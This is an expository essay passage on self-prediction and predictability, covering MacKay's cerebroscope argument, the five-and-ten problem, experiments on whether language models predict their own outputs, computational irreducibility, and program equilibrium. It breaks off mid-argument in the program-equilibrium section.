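MacKay's argument is about belief. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) traces it to a talk MacKay gave in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group that included Turing. MacKay published a version in 1960 as *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. He imagined an instrument, the cerebroscope, that displays every detail of a working brain. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the brain is deterministic and that one part of it, the "cognitive mechanism", physically records everything a person believes.

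1. A woman's cognitive mechanism is in state B. An observer reads B and correctly calculates what she will choose if nobody disturbs her.
2. The observer shows her the complete description of B.
3. If she believes it, she has a new belief, that she is in state B. This belief was not part of B, so her cognitive mechanism is now in a different state and the description is false.
4. If she doesn't believe it, the description may stay true, but only because she rejects it.
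5. So no complete and current description of her cognitive mechanism exists that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.
6. The observer's forecast of her choice depends on such a description, so it has no unconditional claim on her belief either.

In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay wrote that a claim deserves "unconditional assent" if anyone who accepts the theory and data behind it must logically accept it too. The date of the next eclipse is such a claim, because the eclipse will happen whether or not anyone believes the forecast.

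The observer could allow for the effect of the description by looking for one that will become true once the woman believes it. Such a description is a fixed point, and in some cases there may be one. But it would be false if she rejected it, so rejecting it would be no mistake. MacKay concluded that her choice is open from her own standpoint even though the observer can predict it, and that she is free in a real sense even in a deterministic world.

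The last step of MacKay's argument, from complete descriptions of the brain to forecasts of a choice, is weak. A forecast can leave out nearly everything about the brain. If the woman would take $10 over $5 whatever anyone told her, "you will take the $10" is true whether or not she believes it, and she would be wrong to disbelieve it. So MacKay's conclusion holds only for choices that depend on what the agent believes about them. These probably include many difficult choices, but not every voluntary one.

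This kind of openness also probably doesn't amount to freedom. No forecast that reaches the contrarian lamp can come true, yet nobody thinks the lamp is free. Coghill objects that MacKay's original version of the argument commits the modal fallacy of confusing the necessity of a whole "if … then" statement with the necessity of one of its parts. He thinks restating the argument in terms of possible worlds can save it.

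### Probabilities for one's own options

A deliberating agent may at least be able to assign a probability to each of its options, though Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that it can't sensibly do so while choosing among them. Their claim goes further than a view that the philosopher Tomis Kapitan attributes to Richard Taylor and others, that anyone who deliberates must assume the choice is up to them.

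One of their arguments relies on the common practice of measuring a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Someone who thinks rain is 30% likely should pay up to $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $1 more to her. She should pay up to $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses coffee, because she can buy the ticket, choose coffee and come out ahead. By the same reasoning, she should pay up to $10 for a ticket on tea. If these prices were her probabilities, coffee would be 90% likely and tea 100% likely. The prices measure what she can gain by making a ticket pay, not how likely she thinks each choice is.

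The other argument is that such probabilities are useless. Ann should choose the drink she likes better, regardless of how likely she is to choose it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defend self-prediction against these arguments. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure Ann's confidence, since they change the choice she is predicting, but she could still have that confidence. Her probabilities can also be useful. If the shop is about to close, she may need them to decide whether to buy milk before she has settled on coffee.

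The defenders seem to be right about probabilities between 0 and 1, but certainty causes another problem. Decision theorists often have an agent evaluate an action A by the probability of each result B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the agent is certain it won't do A, this is 0 divided by 0. For example, an agent that is sure it will take the $10 can't calculate what would happen if it took the $5 this way.

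### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that uses logical proofs in place of probabilities can do worse and take the smaller bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe one whose program refers to its own text and to the text of a program for the world. The world's program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

"If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y."

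Here x and y can each be $0, $5 or $10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though $10 is obviously more.

Let P be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will eventually find it.
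2. In P, x is $5 and y is $0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world then pays it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself by studying the two programs.
6. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
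7. So there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error, and every statement it has proved is true. P, "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0", looks false because in ordinary speech it describes what would happen if the agent took the $10 instead. In the agent's logic, P is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Thinking for longer won't correct the agent's mistaken choice, because that choice makes P true.

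A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument confuses whether a proof of P exists with whether this agent's search finds it. A proof can exist without the agent finding it, and only finding it affects what the agent does. The objection is fair, because step 1 needs a search long enough to reach the proof. Demski and Garrabrant assume this, so an agent with a short search might escape the problem, but only because it has reasoned less.

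### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent was built to favour one bill, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. In this simple world it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its own value. But misleading proofs like that of P can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world gets more complicated. If somebody rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may again be misleading.

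Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the agent's expectations may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because its circuits would then be damaged. So it may keep going left even if the right path is better.

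The agent could also try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. This method, called epsilon-exploration, works for the two bills if the agent faces the choice often enough. It can fail when others respond to what kind of agent they are dealing with. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could conclude from its experiments that stealing is profitable. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

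Another fix is for the agent to treat a copy of itself as an external agent and ask what would happen to somebody else in its position who took the $10. That agent would get $10, and nothing the first agent can prove about its own choice contradicts this. But it is hard to decide which facts about itself the agent should carry over to the imagined agent. If it carries over everything, the imagined agent is an exact copy and the misleading proof returns, but if it carries over too little, it will leave out the fact that the interviewer reacts to its program. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that the problem looks so easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the work of solving it.

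People manage this without a theory of how to do it. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may have strange ideas about what taking the $5 would imply, perhaps that she was blind, but she still takes the $10. The five-and-ten agent fails because it knows too much about itself. An agent can avoid this failure, and the endless loop, by using a rough self-model that leaves its current choice open until it has compared its options.

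### Language models that predict their own answers

Language models can be used to test whether a machine has any special knowledge of its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave each model the actual prompt and compared its response with its prediction.

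Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself using only what it learned from the examples, the second should predict it equally well.

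| Behaviour to predict | Model trained on itself | Other model, trained on the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mostly short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, mostly short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, giving in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short answers, each model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. More training data didn't remove this advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage disappeared when predicting whether Llama would give in to pressure. Models also failed to beat the simple guess when predicting some properties of their own long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story.

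In a second experiment, Binder and his co-authors changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the model was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

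They suggested self-simulation as the explanation. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", and then find the "u". This wouldn't lead to an endless loop, because the model would be simulating its answer to a simpler question than the one it is considering. Self-simulation would also explain the trouble with stories, which are too long to simulate in one pass through the network. But long answers are hard to predict by any method, so these failures are weak evidence for self-simulation.

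### Later experiments

Another explanation, given in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that two models with different training may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. The paper tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves. It compared what they said about sentences, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from another model with nearly the same knowledge.

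*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which models were better at predicting models similar to themselves, but had no extra advantage in predicting the very same model. The paper accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts. According to the paper, the results don't show that a model is aware of how it processes information.

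Two studies from 2026 reached opposite results with different methods. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict its other behaviour. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. In every family they tested, the model's own explanations were more informative, even when the other model was stronger. This included Gemma 3, which writes no separate reasoning to draw on. But every comparison was with a different family, so similarity within a family could still explain the result.

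*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison as Binder and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and also how they would affect the other model's. Training greatly improved the models' judgments about themselves, but each learned to judge the other just as well, so there was no sign of special access. These models are far smaller than those in the 2024 study, and neither study settles what the strongest models of 2026 can do. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

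### Self-simulation or a learned self-model

Even a real advantage in self-prediction would not prove that a model simulates itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes whether a model has information that outsiders lack from whether it gets that information by monitoring its own processing. In one experiment it discusses, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences, then asked them to report those preferences. Other models couldn't guess the preferences, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. But the training may also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model could look up when asked. The model would then have private information but would be using a learned self-model, much as the coffee drinker uses her habits.

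A learned self-model explains most of the results at least as well as self-simulation does. The best evidence for more than a learned self-model is that GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, though they were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code. They find no evidence that current language models simulate themselves so completely, and call them only "quasi-introspective". The likely obstacles they list include the models' incomplete access to their own workings and limited number of processing steps.

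Researchers could test this more directly by looking inside the network, as Binder and colleagues proposed for models with public parameters, such as Llama. If a model simulates its answer, researchers should be able to find "Fuji" there before the model produces "u". Replacing it with "Everest" should change the answer to "v".

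## Can a simulation run faster than its target?

Faster hardware helps a computer that simulates something else, but not one that simulates itself. Suppose a simulator takes 1,000 steps in the time its target takes one, and needs 10 steps to simulate each of the target's (a slowdown factor of 10). The simulation then runs 100 times as fast as the target. After one second it has worked out the target's state at 100 seconds, so it is 99 seconds ahead, ignoring the time needed to read the starting state. If the two machines took steps at the same rate, the simulator would need 100 seconds to work out the target's first ten, so it would never predict anything.

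### The cost of imitating another machine

Turing's universal machine spends most of its steps searching and copying, but later designs spend far fewer steps on this. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a machine with two tapes can simulate t steps of a target with any number of tapes in time proportional to t log t. The slowdown factor therefore grows only as log t. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, it is about 20 for a run of a million steps and 40 for a trillion. The constants depend on the target, since a longer table of rules takes longer to search.

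The target's heads may be far apart, so a simulator that stores several of the target's tapes on one of its own would have to keep moving its head between their positions. Hennie and Stearns avoided this by keeping the simulator's head near one place and moving the data past it, in blocks that double in size with their distance from the head. The larger a block is, the less often it moves. A simulator with only one tape may be much slower, needing about t² steps.

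The logarithmic factor can't be reduced much. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) base their argument on the time hierarchy theorem, by which machines can solve more problems when given somewhat more time. For example, some problems take more than n² steps but no more than about n² log² n. If a redesigned universal machine ran every program faster by more than a factor of about log² n, it would solve these problems in fewer than n² steps, so they conclude that no redesign can gain that much.

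A simulator that has to simulate only one target can do better, because it can be a copy of that target. Its slowdown factor is then 1, but on equally fast hardware the copy finishes at the same moment as the original, so it can predict only if it has a head start. If the copy gets its input ten seconds before the original does, it stays ten seconds ahead.

In theory, a Turing machine can also cut its number of steps by any constant factor, apart from the time it needs to read its input, by packing several tape squares into one symbol and doing several steps at once. But this requires a more complicated machine, which amounts to faster hardware, and the target could use the same trick. The other way to be faster is to skip work the target doesn't need to do. If the target counts to a billion before giving an answer it already has, a predictor can leave out the counting.

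### Predicting whether a decider will decide

A target that makes decisions may waste very little time. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) treats anything that answers yes-or-no questions as a program, called a decider. Lloyd assumes that decisions follow the laws of physics and that a computer can simulate those laws, if necessary with random numbers or quantum hardware. Deciders therefore include people, phones and a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. A decider d receives a question k and either answers yes or no or runs forever.

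Suppose a program could take any decider and any question and correctly report "yes", "no" or "never". Since a decider can be any Turing machine, this program would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So no general method can always tell whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one. This is true whether or not the decider is deterministic.

The halting argument by itself has little to do with forecasting, because it gives the decider unlimited time. Most decisions have a deadline. For example, a dog that hasn't fled by a certain moment will have to fight. Lloyd therefore limits every decider to T steps, where T may grow with the length of its program and question, and counts a failure to answer within the limit as a no. A predictor can then always find the answer by running the decider for T steps. The remaining problem is whether it can always do so in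 time.

Lloyd shows that it can't, by adapting a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

1. Suppose a program f takes the text of any decider and any question, and always works out the decider's answer within T steps.
2. Write a decider g that takes the text of a decider as its question. It uses f to find out how that decider answers when the question is its own text, and then gives the opposite answer.
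3. Apart from reversing the answer, g only has to run f, so g also finishes within T steps.
4. Give g its own text. It uses f to find out how g will answer, and then gives the opposite answer.
5. So f is wrong about g, although we supposed that it was always right.

This is the diagonal argument again, with programs in place of lamps. Any general method for finding what deciders decide within T steps must therefore sometimes take longer than T steps. (Strictly, g also needs a few steps to copy the text it is given. The trick of packing squares together makes room for them, as long as T grows faster than in proportion to the length of the text.)

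The predictor doesn't have to be very late. Lloyd cites a bound of about T² steps from Hartmanis and Stearns, and the more efficient simulation from 1966 brings this down to about T log T. For a limit of a million steps, a general method sometimes needs more than a million, but about 20 million are always enough, again ignoring constants.

The proof counts steps, not seconds, and it applies only if g can run f before the deadline. If the predictor's hardware is 1,000 times as fast as the deciders', it can take its 20 million steps in a fiftieth of the time they have. It can then predict all of them, because none is fast enough to run the predictor's program and do the opposite of what it predicts. But it would still fail on some decider with hardware as fast as its own.

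### One method for all deciders

Lloyd's theorem is about the worst case for a single method that has to work for every decider. It doesn't rule out predicting a particular decider quickly. For example, Lloyd studied the menu at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, for years and felt free to order anything, but he always chose the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would.

She needed much less effort than he did because she used a coarse model based on his habits. For any single question, a program that just prints the answer is even quicker. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that this is the fastest program for one fixed result, although somebody has to know the result before writing the program.

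Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much computational effort as we do "on average", but his proof doesn't establish this. It constructs a decider that the predictor can't predict in time, but it doesn't show how common such deciders are. The average also depends on how often each kind of decision comes up. Suppose that 95 of a man's next 100 lunches are habitual, and that predicting each of these takes a thousandth of the effort he puts into choosing. Even if predicting each of the other five takes twice his effort, the average prediction takes only about a tenth of his effort.

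Lloyd applies the same argument to self-prediction by letting a decider take the text of any decider, including its own, as an additional input. Such a decider can't always answer questions about its own decisions within its time limit. He sums this up by writing that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". This is fair for an agent that goes through its whole deliberation in advance, but not for one that forecasts its choice from habit.

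Lloyd thinks that this kind of unpredictability explains why people feel free, even if physics determines everything they do. The test in his title consists of four questions that a decider answers about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can model itself and other deciders, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat is too simple to model itself, but a phone's operating system could pass. Lloyd adds that a decider that answers yes to all four is lying. This is too harsh unless the fourth question is about all of its decisions, since the theorem allows it to predict many of them.

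### Processes with and without a known shortcut

Lloyd's proof relies on a decider designed to defeat the predictor. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram suggested that many processes without such a design have no shortcut either. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with substantially less work than running them. He conjectured that most processes are irreducible.

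For a single planet orbiting a star, a formula gives the planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating where it will be in the centuries between. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, add that Kepler's laws describe the orbits of gas planets well while ignoring their individual molecules.

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and all the cells update together. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a rule has to cover eight cases, and there are 256 possible rules. Here are two of them:

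| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under rule 102 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 102, a cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its right neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Rules of this kind are called additive. After two steps, the cell's value is the sum of its own starting value, twice its right neighbour's, and the starting value of the cell two places to the right. The doubled term is always 0, so only the other two values matter. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps a cell's value depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to the right.

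*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses this rule to show how much work a short program can save. Finding the value of that one cell would take 524,800 updates in a step-by-step simulation, but only one addition with the shortcut. The shortcut also works when the number of steps isn't a power of two. For example, 1,000 steps can be split into jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, and the answer is the sum of 64 starting values.

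Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 110, which differs from rule 102 in only one of the eight cases, or for rule 30. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation, given the right starting row. Simulating rule 110 or rule 30 from a single 1 to row 1,000 takes about a million updates, although that row has only 2,001 cells. For some other rules that grow equally fast, such as 90 and 158, Zwirn and Delahaye describe patterns that let a program write down any row directly.

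Some shortcuts work only part of the time. Sunehag mentions Hashlife, Bill Gosper's program for Conway's Game of Life, which stores each block of cells it processes together with what the centre of the block later becomes. When the same block appears again, the program looks up the result. This can save a lot of time when a pattern is repetitive, but very little when it keeps producing new blocks. Chess programs similarly use tables that list the results of positions with few pieces left. The predictor still has to compute these results, but it can do so in advance.

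### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Wolfram's idea combines the claim that nobody can reach the nth state of an irreducible process sooner than by running it with the claim that anyone who reaches it must go through the earlier states. Taken literally, the second claim is too strict. A program could store every row of rule 110 with the 0s and 1s swapped, and swap them back only at the end. It would simulate the automaton without containing any of the automaton's earlier rows.

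Zwirn and Delahaye deal with this by allowing the program to follow approximately the same path. Their definition has three parts:

- An enumerating machine works out the nth state of the process, for any n, and writes down all the earlier states in order on the way. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
- An approximation of an enumerating machine writes down some data for each earlier state instead. A single fixed program P must be able to recover each state from its data, in much less time than the efficient enumerating machine spends on an average state.
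- A process is computationally irreducible if every machine that can work out its nth state, for all n, is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

They then prove that no machine can predict an irreducible process more than a constant factor faster than an efficient simulation of it. Suppose the efficient enumerating machine takes n² steps to reach state n, an average of n steps per state, and P takes √n steps. Let M be any other machine that works out every state. Since the process is irreducible, M must write down data for each earlier state. We can change M so that it also runs P on each piece of data and writes down the resulting state. When n is a million, this adds a billion steps, while the efficient machine takes a trillion in total. The changed machine is an enumerating machine, so it can't be faster than the efficient one by more than a constant factor. M takes almost as long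 as the changed machine, so the same limit applies to M.

In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn also assumes that a process has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum had proved that some problems have no such program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. Blum constructed these problems for his proof, and Zwirn expects ordinary processes to have such a program.

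### Has anyone proved that a process is irreducible?

The theorem applies only to processes that meet the definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process does. They offered only candidates, including rules 30 and 110. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) restates the definition and still refers to candidates.

At least one of the original candidates for an irreducible process was a mistake. Zwirn and Delahaye listed the powers of two, written in decimal. Calculating them in order takes repeated doubling, but squaring 2 four times gives 2^16 and skips most of the powers in between. Zwirn pointed out in 2013 that a machine can calculate powers of three without going through all the smaller ones. A process can therefore look irreducible until somebody finds a faster method.

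Whether a process seems to have a shortcut can also depend on how we describe it. Zwirn cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with a known shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. He notes that finding a shortcut in an equivalent form of one of Wolfram's automata would be more telling. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) objects more generally that irreducibility depends on the level of description, since the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though the motion of its molecules is not.

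Rule 110 can carry out any computation. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that working out a cell in row N therefore requires simulating every step in order, but this doesn't follow. Because rule 110 can imitate other machines without an enormous slowdown, the time hierarchy theorem rules out a shortcut as drastic as rule 102's that works for every starting row. It doesn't rule out smaller savings, or large savings on particular starting rows.

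The same paper also relies on the fact that many problems about cellular automata are P-complete. If many processors working in parallel could solve one of these problems in drastically less time, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve reasonably fast. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. P-completeness is therefore good evidence that extra processors won't help much, though it doesn't show that the total work can't be reduced.

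*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) studies the rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. It reports that 29 approaches to predicting the resulting sequences failed, but presents irreducibility only as a conjecture, because a problem that is hard for all known methods may still have an easy solution. John Conway proved in 1972 that rules of this general type can imitate any Turing machine, but his proof doesn't establish whether the 3n + 1 rule itself is irreducible.

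In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) argues that anything truly autonomous must be unpredictable from outside, because an autonomous agent with arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation, including irreducible ones. But an agent that can run an irreducible process doesn't have to run it. A laptop that could simulate rule 110 is still predictable if it only displays the time. Azadi also treats the irreducibility of rule 110 as established.

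His formal definition has a more basic problem. For almost every input, the shortest program that turns the input into the output must have at least about as many bits as the process takes steps. But the process's own program turns the input into the output, and its length is fixed, so the definition can apply only to processes whose running time stays below some fixed limit. This excludes rule 110 and nearly everything else called irreducible.

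### Must a successful predictor contain a copy of its target?

Krumm and Müller ask how a simulation reaches its answer, even if the answer comes after the event. They imagine John, an emotional cook who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. Sometimes he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night researchers scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a computer, which calculates what he will have for breakfast. The computer may not finish until he has eaten, but when the researchers open the safe, they can still show him that it calculated the omelette without any information about what he did that morning.

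John might conclude that his memories had nothing to do with his choice. Krumm and Müller think this depends on whether the computer had to go through something corresponding to those memories. If it did, the safe contained a second version of his deliberation, and he can still regard that deliberation as the source of the omelette. A process has this property, which they call computational sourcehood, if attempts to reproduce its behaviour, however long they take, typically succeed only by running an almost exact, step-by-step copy of everything that matters in the process.

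The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that irreducibility could at most explain why people's choices appear free. The appeal to sourcehood was a response to this objection. Sourcehood concerns what has to happen for a choice to come about, so a slow simulation matters as much as a fast one.

To make this precise, Krumm and Müller replace John with a Turing machine T and the computer in the safe with a universal machine U. They conjecture that any universal machine must simulate most of its targets step by step. Textbook universal machines, like Turing's, do this, and anyone who knows how they format their tapes can read the target's states from them.

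But U doesn't have to do this for every target. Krumm and Müller describe a machine that calculates an enormous prime number and then halts without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program, or any of infinitely many trivial variants of it, and halt at once. Krumm and Müller therefore claim only that each universal machine has to simulate a sufficiently diverse set of targets, and they don't yet define "sufficiently diverse" exactly.

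It is harder to define what counts as containing a copy. The obvious test is whether some simple procedure can read T's states from U's states. Krumm and Müller found two problems with this test:

- **The clock.** Suppose a machine does nothing but count its own steps, by writing one more 1 on its tape each time. A procedure could read the number of 1s and then simulate T for that many steps itself. By the test, the clock would contain a copy of every Turing machine, although the reading procedure does all the work. Limiting the procedure to a time proportional to the length of the tape doesn't help, because a longer count also gives it more time.
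- **The encrypted simulation.** Suppose a universal machine simulates T step by step but encrypts every part of T's working tape that it isn't using at the moment, with a code that takes extremely long to calculate. No simple procedure could read T's states, so this machine would seem to fail the test even though it contains all of them.

The second argument is informal and relies on three assumptions that Krumm and Müller state but don't prove. It also counts only against the test, because the encrypted machine does what they conjecture universal machines must do.

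Krumm and Müller's last proposal requires the reading procedure to preserve structure rather than be simple. If two states of T are close, there must be two close states of U that represent them. In a textbook simulation, changing one symbol on T's tape means changing only a few symbols on U's. The clock fails this test, since some states of T that differ in a single symbol have extremely different clock readings, if they have any at all. But Krumm and Müller have no rigorous definition of "close" that would suit all machines, and they suspect that counting the symbols that differ is not the right one.

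The conjecture is about universal machines, which must handle every possible target, so proving it wouldn't show that predicting John alone requires a copy of him. A neighbour who has noticed that he makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary can predict it each year without one. In 2021, Krumm and Müller wrote that they were "not able to settle" the conjecture. The later version of their paper, *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), still leaves open whether sourcehood has a satisfactory definition.

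## Agents that try to predict each other

Faster hardware can make up for a slow simulation, but not if the target is waiting for the simulator to finish. Suppose two programs, A and B, play a game, and each can read the other's code. A runs B to predict its move, but B starts by running A, the simulated A starts by running another B, and so on. Neither program ever makes a move, and doubling the speed of both computers only makes them add copies twice as fast. The agent that simulated its own choice between two bills got stuck in the same way, but here the loop passes through two programs, and neither simulates itself directly.

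### Two programs in a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists often study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can take $1 or give the other player $3. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting, so the players earn these amounts (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | $3, $3 | $0, $4 |
| A defects | $4, $0 | $1, $1 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. If both defect for this reason, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

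Now let each player submit a program that reads the other program and then moves. One obvious choice is a copier, which runs its opponent and does whatever the opponent does. A copier works well if only one player uses it, because the other player then earns $3 by cooperating and only $1 by defecting. When two copiers meet, neither halts. Nothing contradictory stands in their way, since it would be consistent for both to cooperate and also for both to defect, but the simulations never reach either result. (If one program copied and the other did the opposite, no pair of moves would be consistent, as in Wolpert's theorem on mutual inference.)

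With a time limit, the copiers would fall back on their defaults, like the agent with the two bills. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a researcher in this field, describes a tournament whose rules disqualified any program that ran too long. Many entrants avoided simulation and had their programs search the opponent's text for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program in an earlier tournament contained words that such programs looked for, but defected anyway.

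A stricter check of the text does work. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both earn $3, and a player who switches to any other program will face a defector and earn $1 at most. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called it a program equilibrium. He also proved that, in any game, players whose programs compare texts can reach in equilibrium any outcome that their independent strategies could produce, provided it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when everyone else tries to keep it low.

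Comparing texts avoids the loop because neither program has to predict anything. But it is fragile, since one extra space in either text makes both programs defect.

### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the copier by making it cooperate outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise the program runs its opponent, with its own text as the opponent's input, and copies the result.

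Suppose two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05. The outermost program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and a 95% chance of running its opponent, which has the same two chances, and so on. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without running its opponent. The program that called it copies this move, and so does each program above that, up to the outermost one. On average, the outermost program sets off (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulated runs, or 20 runs counting its own. The chance of a hundred or more simulated runs is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chance that the runs go on forever is zero, so the two programs always cooperate.

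Suppose a player submits a program that defects with probability q instead. The player gains $1 whenever it defects. But Oesterheld's program will copy a defection with probability (1 − ε)q, and each copied defection costs the player $3. Defecting therefore pays only if 3(1 − ε) is less than 1, so ε must be above two-thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit. The player's program can't be written to cooperate only when it is being simulated, because it receives exactly the same input in the simulation as in the real game.

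If the opponent randomises, though, the simulated run and the real run use different random numbers, so Oesterheld's program samples the opponent's behaviour rather than predicting its actual move. A sample is enough because the program only has to make defection unprofitable on average.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. His program does the same within a single round, using nested simulations in place of earlier rounds. Filan objects that this seems wasteful, because a smaller ε means more runs that achieve nothing. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the situation and skip most of them. Filan also complains that the program cooperates with opponents that would cooperate regardless, such as a rock with "cooperate" written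 on it. Oesterheld isn't sure how bad this is, because an opponent that looks like a rock may be part of another player's scheme, in which other programs check how the program treated the rock.

### Proofs in place of simulation

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. One such program, a prover, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two provers have to reason about each other's reasoning, but they don't get stuck in a loop as two copiers do. They avoid it because of Löb's theorem, which led the five-and-ten agent to take the smaller bill but helps here. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that two provers cooperate, and Andrew Critch later showed that this still holds when they search only proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

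Oesterheld asked whether a prover would also cooperate with his simulating program, and found that it does:

1. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates with the prover, the prover cooperates, because that is how it works.
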